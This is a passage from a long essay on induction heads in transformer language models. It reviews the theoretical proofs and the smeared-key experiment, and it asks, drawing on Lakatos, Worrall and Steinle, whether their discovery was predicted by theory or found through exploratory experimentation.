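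Theorists have since made the comparison between one and two layers much more exact. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit weights for a two-layer model with one head per layer. The construction uses three lookup tables. The first pairs each position with the one before it, the second pairs each token with the copy of itself that the first head has moved one place forward, and the third pairs each token the second head attends to with that token's logit. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) also proves that two single-head attention layers without MLPs are enough to implement an induction head. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens rather than just one.

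The limit on one-layer models is harder to prove. The 2021 argument shows that a single head's score lacks the necessary term, but a wide enough model might do the task another way, such as with many heads that each attend a fixed distance back. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that any such model must get bigger as the text gets longer.

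Their proof imagines two people who share the work of running the model. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit at that place in Alice's string. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know Bob's number, so in general she must send at least $k$ bits. The trick is to turn this into an induction problem by putting a symbol from Bob in front of every bit of Alice's. Bob uses a question mark for the place he wants and 0 everywhere else, and then adds a question mark at the end. If Alice has 1011 and Bob wants the third bit, the text is:

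0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The induction rule finds the earlier question mark and outputs the token after it, which is Alice's third bit. If a one-layer transformer can do this, Alice and Bob can run it together. An attention head computes a weighted average, so Alice can send Bob the weighted average of her positions and their total weight. Bob combines these with his own positions to get the answer. The length of Alice's message is proportional to $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the embedding dimension and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. Since she needs at least $k$ bits, and the text has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

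With two layers, Alice can no longer calculate her summary without Bob, because a previous-token head puts his symbols into the keys at her positions. Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the length of the text.

This shows that no one-layer model of fixed size can solve the task for arbitrarily long texts, but it doesn't rule out the models in the 2021 paper. A text of 2,048 tokens has room for only 1,023 of Alice's bits. A model with 12 heads and 768 dimensions has $hm = 9{,}216$, which exceeds 1,023 even before multiplying by the precision, so the theorem leaves open the possibility that a one-layer model of that size could solve the task at that length.

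The evidence that one-layer models do badly comes from experiments. Bietti and colleagues generated text from the letter statistics of Shakespeare, but gave a few trigger letters successors that stayed fixed within each sequence and changed between sequences. A one-layer model predicted the successors correctly about 55% of the time after their first appearance. A two-layer model got over 99% right when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied.

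### Does training find the circuit?

Elhage and colleagues could only speculate about why their model learned induction heads and no other significant composition. They suggested that a couple of induction heads had "outcompeted" a few skip-trigram heads for a place in the second layer, and that no other kind of composition could. The theorists who later tried to derive induction heads from the training process all knew what they were trying to derive, so their results can't show that anyone could have predicted the heads in 2021. The results do show how much has to be added to the path expansion before induction heads follow from it.

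Bietti and colleagues sketched a proof that three gradient steps are enough to form an induction head. The model first learns to copy whatever it attends to, then to match the trigger, and finally to attend to the previous token. Copying can come first because when a trigger recurs, the right answer is always somewhere in the earlier text, so raising the probability of every token seen so far helps a little. The proof assumes unlimited data and fixed random embeddings, and it trains the three matrices one after another.

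*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) explains why training produces a previous-token head, which the path expansion leaves open. The paper uses sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, with probabilities that change between sequences. In such a sequence, the previous token carries more information about the current one than any earlier token does. The paper proves that the gradient for the first layer's attention reflects this information, so attention to the previous token grows fastest and eventually takes nearly all the weight.

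The theorem depends partly on observation. Nichani and colleagues first trained a fuller model and saw that almost all its weights stayed small. In the second layer, the only block that grew was the one comparing the current token with what the first head had written, which is K-composition. For the proof, they kept only the blocks that had grown, started the second layer with a slight preference for matching identical tokens, and trained the first layer before the second. Bietti and colleagues' proof uses the reverse order, so neither theorem shows which layer an ordinary training run would learn first.

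In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) assumed less about the final circuit. Their model learns to recall which label went with which item earlier in a text. They proved that, although it has $28D^2$ parameters for data vectors of dimension $D$, its weights can change in only 19 independent ways during training. The proof requires that all weights start at zero and that the data be unlimited and have no preferred direction. The proof doesn't establish which of the 19 will grow. In experiments, three did, and together they formed an induction head. Muşat and colleagues then proved, for a model in which only those three can change, that they always appear in the same order and that the time they take grows with the square of the context length. So researchers again identified the circuit by experiment before proving how it forms.

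Real training runs may also pass through simpler solutions. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that first-layer heads reduce the loss directly early in training, perhaps by using skip-trigrams. After the induction heads have formed, removing that direct contribution lowers accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

The clearest evidence that architecture alone isn't enough to produce an induction head comes from Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. Their model sees a trigger token twice and has to predict the token that followed it the first time. In every training sequence, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is always in the exact middle. With three irrelevant tokens in each gap, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the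 answer is at position 5. A model can get every training example right by attending to the middle position and ignoring what the tokens are.

Which solution the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of a gap of length $\ell$, Kawata and colleagues measure variety by the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

A lower $R$ means the gaps vary more in length. If every gap has the same length, $R$ is 1. If gaps of 10 to 19 tokens are equally likely, it is about 0.14. The paper proves that the model learns an induction head when $R$ is below a certain threshold, and that above a slightly different threshold it learns the positional shortcut and fails on texts with unequal gaps. Both thresholds fall as the number of possible triggers rises. The proof uses a one-layer model with the previous token already written into each position,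 and trains each matrix with a single large gradient step. It therefore assumes half of the circuit, and even then training doesn't produce the other half if the gaps vary too little.

Newer work still builds on the known circuit. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) starts from a first layer that copies the preceding token and analyses only how the second layer learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) follows 12 training runs of a three-layer model with one head per layer, in which three induction circuits compete. Someone who correctly predicted that this model would learn induction would therefore still have to watch it train to find out which circuit it used.

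## What did the theory predict after the heads had been seen?

By the end of 2021, the researchers had described what induction heads do and explained how the heads do it, through shifted keys and K-composition. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues added the bolder hypothesis that induction heads cause most in-context learning.

Testing these claims can show whether they had consequences beyond the facts they were meant to explain, but not that theory predicted induction heads, because the researchers had already seen them. A test that supports the description of the heads also may not support the mathematics of attention.

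### Random tokens

Elhage and colleagues illustrated the behaviour with the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but acknowledged that one well-known passage couldn't give much confidence about how the heads behave in general. In ordinary text, a simpler head can look like an induction head. After "Mr", for example, it might attend to an earlier "Dursley" only because it has learned that surnames follow "Mr". So they used what they called "likely the hardest test one can give them", a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help with such a text, but the induction rule should still work.

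If the random sequence is $L$ tokens long, the rule implies a different attention pattern in each copy. In the first copy there is almost nothing to match, so the head should attend to the start token. At position $i$ in the second copy, it should attend to position $i-L+1$, just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. In the third copy, positions $i-L+1$ and $i-2L+1$ fit the rule equally well, so the head should divide its attention between them unless it is biased toward nearby tokens.

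Elhage and colleagues plotted each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position, which hides attention that moves little information. They published the patterns as a picture, without a score, and considered them "pretty strong evidence" for their hypothesis.

The researchers probably hadn't used random text to arrive at the hypothesis, in which case this was a use-novel prediction. It may also have been a temporal prediction, but they don't say when they first ran the test. Either way, the prediction came from the description of the behaviour. Someone who had noticed the pattern in Harry Potter could have made it without knowing what a QK circuit is. Elhage and colleagues discuss how K-composition produces the behaviour only after presenting this result.

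Olsson and colleagues later made the same test part of the definition of an induction head. They feed a model 25 random tokens repeated four times and measure how much attention each head gives to the tokens that the induction rule picks out. A head that fails is by definition not an induction head, so the test can no longer produce a counterexample. It is still an open question whether all the heads that pass work by shifted keys, and answering it requires looking at the weights.

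### Positive eigenvalues

If the explanation is right, the matrix $W$ in the K-composition term $\text{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W$ should match identical tokens, and the head's OV circuit should copy. Each matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. That is about 2.5 billion entries, too many to check by reading, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the signs of the eigenvalues.

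A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $Mv = \lambda v$. In an OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, and $Mv$ is what attending to that combination adds to the logits. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the combination raises its own logits. In $W$, a positive eigenvalue means that a combination of current tokens gives a high score to positions preceded by the same combination.

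The eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. In an OV circuit, each diagonal entry is the amount by which a token raises its own logit, so if the eigenvalues are mostly positive, tokens tend to raise their own logits on average. Three matrices for a vocabulary of two tokens show how far this goes:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

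The left matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and each token mainly promotes itself. The middle one has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and each token promotes only the other. The right one has eigenvalues 2 and 1, but its second token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues knew of such exceptions, so they treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof.

Olsson and colleagues summarize the OV circuit's eigenvalues in one number by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix, where positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common. When Elhage and colleagues plotted attention heads by how positive their QK and OV eigenvalues were, all the induction heads fell in the corner where both are strongly positive.

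The OV half of this result is an accommodation. Copying is part of the behaviour to be explained, and in his Stanford seminar Olah had used OV eigenvalues to pick out the heads in the first place. The researchers also knew that copying was common even in one-layer models.

The QK half is more plausibly a use-novel prediction, because the high composition scores that singled out these heads didn't imply positive eigenvalues. (Whether the test is still circular depends on how theory shaped the observations.) But the researchers already knew that these heads find identical tokens, even in random text. In a model where the heads have hardly any other source of information about the preceding token, that behaviour almost requires a $W$ that matches identical tokens.

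The prediction could still have failed. The matching might have depended on a term that combines information brought to both positions, or the eigenvalues might have summarized a huge matrix poorly. So although the researchers had reason to expect the result, it is good evidence that the framework serves its purpose, which is to let researchers find a known behaviour in a model's weights.

Olsson and colleagues later ran a broader version of the test. For heads beyond the first layer of their small attention-only models, they combined the $W$ matrices from all earlier heads, giving more weight to those that attend to the previous token. The sum of the combined matrix's eigenvalues correlated well with how the head behaved on repeated random tokens. This comparison includes heads that aren't induction heads, so it could have revealed heads with the right weights and the wrong behaviour.

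### Larger models

Elhage and colleagues worked out their theory on toy models, but they also write that large models form many induction heads, built on K-composition with a previous-token head. They present this as something they have already seen and will document in their next paper, and they use a head from a larger model to illustrate key shifting, so it was not a prediction made in advance. There isn't much of a case for calling it use-novel either, since experiments on large models also informed the framework.

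Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in all six of their full-scale models, which ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Some heads in the largest model also did things the original description didn't cover. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another worked on made-up lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

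Olsson and colleagues find it natural that a mechanism for matching tokens should also match more abstract features. That seems reasonable, but it's an explanation after the fact, because in his seminar Olah had already shown a head that matches French with English. Olsson and colleagues also report a few heads, in models with more than 16 layers, that attend to the right token and then lower its logit. They had no reason from the theory to expect these heads, and list them among their unexplained findings.

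A different kind of induction head is a more promising candidate for a prediction. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that models with positional information in the residual stream could use a second algorithm. A few months later, Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, uses this algorithm, with Q-composition in place of K-composition. If the researchers worked out the algorithm before examining GPT-2, the algebra of composition led them to a mechanism nobody had seen. They don't say which came first, and they give no measurements.

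### One-layer models and the jump

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within a narrow window early in training, then stays roughly constant. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads form in the same window of training.

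If induction heads cause this jump and need two layers, one-layer models shouldn't show the jump, and they don't. But the researchers already knew this. Olah had described the difference in his seminar, and Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that one-layer transformers follow different scaling laws from deeper ones. If Olah found the heads by comparing one-layer and two-layer models, the heads' absence from one-layer models isn't even use-novel. Olsson and colleagues say they would predict this result, but call it "pretty weak evidence by itself", because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways.

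The timing is suggestive too. More than 75% of the models' final in-context learning appears during the window, and their mistakes change in the way induction would change them. For example, the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage becomes harder to predict, because "Dursley" followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" and the model now expects it again. This evidence is all correlational, and Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn in this window to compose layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. For the full-scale models, they also had only about 15 snapshots from all of training, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising there. In 2024, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* still described the timing as an "interesting coincidence".

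Olsson and colleagues obtained causal evidence by removing attention heads from trained models, one at a time, in more than 50,000 tests. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, and removing most of the other heads increased in-context learning. The results were harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, because MLPs can interact with the heads. They did not run these tests on the full-scale models.

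### The smeared-key experiment

Removing a head shows what a trained model relies on, but it doesn't test why one layer isn't enough. According to the explanation by shifted keys, a second layer matters because it lets a key depend on the token before the one being scored. If that is correct, a model that gets this dependence by some other means should not need the second layer. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the keys directly, in what they call a "smeared key" architecture:

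$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the key that head $h$ computes at position $j$. The head learns the number $\alpha^h$ during training, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The head uses each token's own key when this value is 1 and the previous token's key when it is 0. The first token has no predecessor, so its key doesn't change.

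Take the sequence S A B C A, where S is the start token, and suppose that a matching token scores 4 and any other token scores 0. When the head reads the second A, it divides its attention as follows:

| $\sigma(\alpha)$ | S | A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 48.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 48.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 4.1% | 30.6% |
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

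An even mixture isn't enough, because the head then attends to each A as much as to B. Training has to shift the mixture towards the previous token, and it still has to produce a QK circuit that matches and an OV circuit that copies. So the change makes an induction head possible in one layer but doesn't guarantee one. The change is also very small, adding 12 parameters to a one-layer model with 12 heads.

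Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads were the main cause of in-context learning, the jump should now occur in one-layer models and might occur earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the expectations. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the jump, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way did not. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. The main text refers to "two-layer and larger models", but according to the details at the end of the paper, the only smeared-key models presented have one and two layers. The paper covers 34 models, but this experiment used only two modified models and their controls. Each was trained once, on about 10 billion tokens, so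 the difference in timing between the two-layer models comes from a single pair of runs. The one-layer result is more convincing because it concerns whether the jump happens at all.

That result also partly addresses the worry that the jump comes from models learning to compose layers in general. A one-layer model has no layers to compose, yet it still shows the jump when its keys are smeared. General composition is therefore not necessary for the jump, though other composed heads could still account for much of it in larger models. Smeared keys might also help heads that aren't induction heads, since they let any head respond to a token's predecessor. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning.

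Their ratings of the evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning show how much depends on the size of the model.

| Evidence | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the jump | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
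| Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No data |

Other researchers have since asked whether a small change to attention lets a single layer perform induction, as in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. An informal LessWrong post, *1 layer induction heads and some research*, reports that one layer forms induction heads on a synthetic task if its two heads run in sequence, but not if they run in parallel.

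### How much is a successful prediction worth?

The smeared-key result is the best candidate for a real prediction from the theory, and the prediction was very probably made before the result was known. It's hard to see why anyone would have built this architecture without already thinking that induction depends on shifted keys, and nobody could have known the result before training the models. But the prediction and the result appeared in the same paper, so there's no independent record of what the researchers expected. People may disagree about whether this supports the theory more than a good explanation of known facts would, depending on what they think is special about prediction.

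The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished healthy research programmes from failing ones by their predictions. A progressive programme keeps predicting novel facts, some of which turn out to be true, while in a degenerating one researchers only adjust their theories after each surprise, even if the theories eventually fit everything. Lakatos later accepted Zahar's case for use-novelty, and in the 1970s he and Zahar applied it to Copernicus. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Lakatos and Zahar argued that this motion still supported Copernicus's theory, because it follows from treating the Earth as a moving planet, whereas Ptolemy had needed extra assumptions to produce it.

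By this standard, the fact that one-layer models don't show the jump could support the theory, even though the researchers already knew it. But nobody outside the group knows whether that fact helped them arrive at the theory. The smeared-key result doesn't have this problem because it didn't exist when they worked out how induction heads use shifted keys.

Worrall explains more exactly what accommodation fails to do. When researchers use a fact to settle something a general theory leaves open, the fact supports the completed version, assuming the general theory is right, but it doesn't support the general theory itself. This fits induction heads well. The circuits framework left open which compositions a trained model would use, and researchers learned from the heads' behaviour which one mattered and what it did. So that behaviour supports the explanation by shifted keys if one already accepts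 the framework, but it is much weaker evidence for the framework.

The smeared-key result did not fill in any detail that the explanation had left open, so in Worrall's view it can support the explanation in the stronger way. That would be true even if someone had trained such models by chance in 2019 and forgotten about them, as long as nobody used the result to develop the theory.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), defend prediction for a more practical reason. A curve with enough adjustable terms can pass through every point in a dataset and still predict the next one badly, because it has fitted the noise as well as the trend. If someone fits a curve to all the data, others may not be able to tell whether she has overfitted. If she fits it to half the data and correctly predicts the other half, she probably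 hasn't. On this view, a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist avoided overfitting, and it adds little if people can check for overfitting another way.

Neural networks have so many heads, and so many possible interactions between them, that a determined researcher could probably find a plausible explanation for almost any attention pattern in a single model. The smeared-key experiment guards against this because it applied the explanation to a new architecture, where one that merely fitted the original model would have had no particular reason to succeed. The expectation for one-layer models deserves more credit than the one for deeper models, because Olsson and colleagues wrote that the jump "will happen" in the former but only that it "perhaps might happen earlier" in the latter. If the two-layer model had jumped at the usual time, they could have kept their hypothesis without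 much difficulty.

The record is also incomplete, which matters more on Hitchcock and Sober's view than on Worrall's. In their contribution statement, Olsson and colleagues mention "many iterations of experiments that didn't make it into the final paper." This is normal in research, but some of those experiments may have tested predictions that failed. One success in one attempt is better evidence that a method of theorising avoids overfitting than one success in ten, and readers can't tell how many attempts there were.

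Even if the prediction deserves full credit, it supports only part of the framework. A one-layer model with smeared keys contains no K-composition, because the architecture itself shifts the keys. The model's success supports the analysis of the QK circuit, according to which an ordinary one-layer head can't take account of the token before the one it is scoring. The claim that ordinary two-layer models overcome this limit through K-composition depends on other evidence, such as the eigenvalues of $W$. The experiment doesn't test V-composition or virtual attention heads.

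## Does the discovery meet Steinle's definition of exploratory experimentation?

The smeared-key experiment fits a traditional picture of science, in which researchers use a theory to predict a result and then run an experiment to see whether they were right. Friedrich Steinle has argued since the 1990s that experimenters do much more than test theories. In *Exploratives Experimentieren*, he says that the philosopher Karl Popper stated the traditional view most clearly. Popper gave experiment two paragraphs in his most famous book and called it a handmaid, used only to answer questions that come from theory. Philosophers disagreed with Popper about many things, but hardly any of them challenged his view of experiment until the 1980s.

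Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, used the name exploratory experimentation for work that specific theories don't drive. Researchers typically do it when they have no theory of the subject or, more fundamentally, no conceptual framework for it. He doesn't mean that they try things at random. In *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), the introduction to his book on the origins of electrodynamics, he places it somewhere between testing a theory and "mindless fumbling about with an apparatus". His guidelines come to roughly this:

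1. Vary many experimental conditions systematically.
2. Find out which conditions the effect can't do without.
3. Look for stable rules, often of the form "if this, then that".
4. Find concepts or other representations that can express those rules, and revise the old ones if necessary.
5. Build an arrangement that contains only the indispensable conditions, so that the rule is easy to see.

Beauchemin and Staley point out in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that Steinle calls these "typical guidelines" and not criteria, so an episode can fit them to varying degrees.

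The fourth guideline depends on a distinction between concepts, empirical laws and theories. For example, researchers can sort effects into electrical and magnetic ones by how they look without any view on whether some hidden emanation causes them all. But they can't test a hypothesis until they have a reliable language to state it in. Steinle is most interested in what he calls formative periods, when the existing language has failed and people have to build a new one while they experiment.

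### Ampère's first three weeks

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery deflects a compass needle. Researchers across Europe easily repeated the experiment, but they struggled to describe what they saw. They were used to forces that attract or repel, and the wire seemed to do neither. The needle turned sideways, one way above the wire and the other way below it. Steinle writes that early reports often took half a page to describe a battery, a wire and a needle, using compass points and even the experimenter's position. Each description applied only to that one experiment.

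André-Marie Ampère, a mathematics professor in Paris who was new to electricity, took up the problem that September. The Earth's magnetism also acts on a compass needle, so the angle at which the needle settles depends on both the Earth and the wire. Ampère mounted a needle so that the Earth's magnetism couldn't turn it. Near a current, this "astatic" needle settled at right angles to the wire.

Ampère still needed a way to say which side the north pole would be on, because the answer in terms like "east" or "up" changed whenever he moved the wire. So he imagined a person lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head. The north pole always points to that person's left. He also put a needle next to the battery and found that it turned as if the current ran through the battery as well, which supported the idea of a single closed circuit.

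The concepts of a circuit and of the left of a current reduce half a page of description to one sentence: a needle shielded from the Earth's influence settles across the current, with its north pole to the left. This rule holds for any position of wire and needle. It doesn't explain why the needle behaves this way, and people can use it without a theory of magnetism.

Historians overlooked this phase for a long time, partly because of how Ampère later described his work. Steinle reconstructed it from manuscripts that earlier scholars didn't know, and he concludes that Ampère had no clear research programme until the end of those three weeks. In the following months, Ampère worked quite differently and put much of his effort into precise measurement. So a project can begin with a few weeks of exploration that may be missing from its later publications. Even if the published analysis of induction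 heads is full of theory, Olah could still have found them during a short exploratory phase.

### What the researchers varied

The case for exploration can start from a fair amount of documented variation, most of it in the 2021 paper and the rest in the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues.

| Condition | What the researchers tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | None, one, two, and up to 40 | Induction heads appear with two or more |
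| MLP layers | Left out or included | Induction heads form either way |
| Text | A novel, and repeated random tokens | The same heads follow the rule on both |
| Head examined | Individual heads in both layers | Only some heads beyond the first layer follow the rule |
| Information about position | Only in queries and keys, or in the residual stream as well | A different form of composition becomes possible |

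The first row is less informative than it seems, because a model with no attention layers has no attention heads. The informative comparison is between one-layer and two-layer models.

Some passing remarks suggest that Elhage and colleagues looked more widely than their paper shows. They write that small two-layer models "often (though not always)" use only K-composition with a single first-layer head, and they mention other two-layer models in which the earlier head attends a little further back than the previous token. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. They could make these remarks only after examining a good number of models, but they don't say how many, or whether they did so before or after they knew about induction heads.

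The variation also showed that induction heads don't need MLPs, familiar words, or any of the statistics of ordinary language. Identifying unnecessary conditions is often the most useful result of such a survey, and here it would not have required a theory of composition.

The case is weaker for the conditions that induction heads do need. Comparing one-layer and two-layer models suggests that a second layer is indispensable, but the smeared-key experiment later showed that one layer is enough if the architecture shifts the keys. Induction heads therefore need keys that contain information about the preceding token, and a second layer is the usual way to provide it. Steinle's second guideline calls for this kind of correction, but Olsson and colleagues made it by designing an experiment around the explanation they already had.

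The other candidate is the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues describe the induction heads they found as "totally reliant" on it. They inferred this mathematically from the weights, using composition scores and eigenvalues. An exploratory experimenter would have switched off the previous-token head to see whether the induction heads stopped working, but Elhage and colleagues don't report doing this. They note that they could adapt their method of removing groups of paths to test K-composition, though they give results only for V-composition.

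### A rule and a way to see it

The third guideline fits much better. Elhage and colleagues state what induction heads do in two conditionals, one for a token that has occurred before and one for a token that hasn't. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, notes that Steinle's regularities often have this "if-then" form. Like Ampère's rule, the rule about induction heads describes behaviour without explaining it, and Elhage and colleagues state it before they discuss how the heads work.

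In their plots, Elhage and colleagues hide attention that moves little information, which makes the rule easier to see. They mention that Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced the same approach, so the representation wasn't new, but Steinle's guideline requires only that it suit the rule.

Ampère used an astatic needle to remove the influence of the Earth's magnetism, so that he could see what the wire did by itself. Random tokens similarly remove the influence of ordinary language. In both cases, removing a second cause that is otherwise always present makes the rule easier to see.

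The difference is that Ampère was trying to find a rule, while Elhage and colleagues already had one and introduced the random sequence as a better test of it. Someone could have found the rule by running the same experiment earlier, out of curiosity, but the published record contains only the test.

A two-layer attention-only model is also a good example of the simple arrangement in the fifth guideline. It contains little beyond what an induction head needs, and the effect stands out clearly. Steinle found the same aim in Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism and calls it "reduction to the simple case". But a reduction starts with an effect that somebody has already seen in more complicated conditions, whereas Elhage and colleagues say they started with the simplest possible models and worked up. Whether they reduced the phenomenon to a simple case depends on whether Olah first saw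 an induction head in a large model or in a two-layer model that the group had simplified for other reasons.

### A new concept or a new name?

Unlike Ampère's "left of the current", the term "induction head" didn't let people state a rule that they couldn't state before. A researcher in 2020 could have said that a certain head attends to whatever followed the last occurrence of the current token, and colleagues would have understood, because "head", "attend" and "token" were already in use. Elhage and colleagues trace the study of attention patterns back to visualisations by Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, and mention several later papers that matched individual heads to grammatical structures. In the Stanford seminar, Olah briefly described the behaviour on the name Dursley before he introduced the term.

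So at the level of behaviour, "induction head" is closer to a name for a newly noticed class. That may still count for something, because a good classification can make new regularities visible. Steinle treats classifying plants by their form as a different activity from theorising about a life force. "In-context learning improves when induction heads form" is a claim about a class of heads, and nobody could have made it before grouping those heads together.

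The history of the term after 2021 also follows Steinle's pattern. Steinle says that concepts are provisional during a formative period and later become fixed, after which researchers use them to ask further questions without reconsidering the concepts themselves. Olsson and colleagues fixed the concept of an induction head when they tightened its definition. Steinle's *Challenging Established Concepts* (2002) begins with a passage by the Polish physician and philosopher Ludwik Fleck, who observed that experiments become better defined as a field matures, until the only remaining questions are whether something exists and perhaps how much of it there is. The smeared-key experiment addressed a question of this kind, which nobody would have had a reason to ask without the concept of an induction head: does the jump in in-context learning occur in a one-layer model?

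Composition is a better candidate for a new concept in Steinle's stronger sense. A previous-token head is dull on its own because it only looks back one step. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who doesn't understand K-composition will "totally misunderstand" the head's purpose, since its output determines where another head attends. Ampère's battery is a parallel case. It had seemed to drive the effect from outside, but the concept of a circuit made it part of the path along which the current flows. Composition likewise makes two heads with separate behaviors parts of one mechanism.

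Other concepts were still unsettled when the 2021 paper came out. The authors say they found it hard to define copying. Besides eigenvalues, they considered measuring how much each token raises its own logit, or how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. All these measures suggested that the heads copy, but the authors weren't confident that any of them captured the idea. The heads that copy gender and tense made the problem worse, because they plainly copy something, but not tokens.

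In the most attractive version of the exploratory account, the group was examining models without all the concepts it needed, the strange behaviour of some heads led it to the idea of composition, and that idea then explained the heads. The credit statement fits this version well, because it lists the discovery of induction heads among the contributions to the framework. But composition is part of the framework, so this version works only if the heads helped to produce the idea. If Olah had the idea first and the heads only illustrated it, the concept came from theoretical work.

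### What counts against the fit

Ørsted's effect surprised physicists, and their existing concepts could not explain it. With transformers, by contrast, engineers had designed the architecture and published its equations, and they could read every weight. Seeing an attention head continue a repeated pattern did not overturn any established belief about them.

The known equations are a weaker objection than they seem, because they don't specify the weights that training will produce. Anthropic's researchers knew the architecture completely but had no theory of what trained heads would do. Beauchemin and Staley quote the physicist Peter Mättig, who holds that exploratory experiments are distinguished by the lack of a "target theory", meaning a theory of the thing under study. By that criterion, the discovery might still count as exploratory. Steinle's own description requires the lack of either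 a theory or a conceptual framework, and the discovery meets the weaker of these two conditions.

But the equations change what experiments have to accomplish. Ampère couldn't derive "left of the current" from anything he knew, and the concept might have failed the next time he moved the wire. K-composition can't fail in that way, because it refers to a term in the attention score of every two-layer model, whatever the weights are. Experiments can show that the term is tiny or does something uninteresting, but they can't show that the concept is incoherent. Much of Steinle's account is about how experiments and new concepts stabilise one another, and here algebra had already stabilised the concept.

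The group also had a research programme. Before the work on language models, Olah and others had tried to reverse-engineer a vision model called InceptionV1 in a series of articles known as the Distill Circuits thread. That project gave the group the aim of finding small, readable algorithms in a network's weights, the word "circuit", and a reason to expect success. Elhage and colleagues say that the approach needed significant rethinking for language models, because attention heads are unlike anything in the vision models and the linear residual stream rules out some of the old methods. Their situation was therefore between Ampère's and ordinary research, since their vocabulary had gaps but was still usable.

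Having a definite aim doesn't in itself disqualify them. Elliott points out that even in Steinle's classic cases, the investigators sometimes knew what phenomenon they were looking for, such as an electric current produced by a moving magnet, but had to explore because they didn't know what conditions would produce it. If Olah was looking for the cause of the bump in the training curve, that search could have been exploratory in the same sense. Charles Dufay, who distinguished two kinds of electricity in the 1730s and is another of Steinle's main examples, also cared about hypotheses. The historian Bycroft argues that Dufay valued strange phenomena as a way to correct and confirm hypotheses as well as to discover regularities.

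The objection that the published experiments varied so little is harder to answer. Someone working through the path expansion would naturally vary the number of layers, since each new layer adds one factor to the product. The 2021 paper goes from zero layers to one and then to two, and at each step it derives the equations before examining a trained model. Anyone interested in neural networks might vary depth, though, and Kaplan and colleagues had already done so in their study of scaling laws, without a theory of circuits. Leaving out the MLPs is stronger evidence that theory guided the experiments, because the researchers did it partly for the sake of the mathematics.

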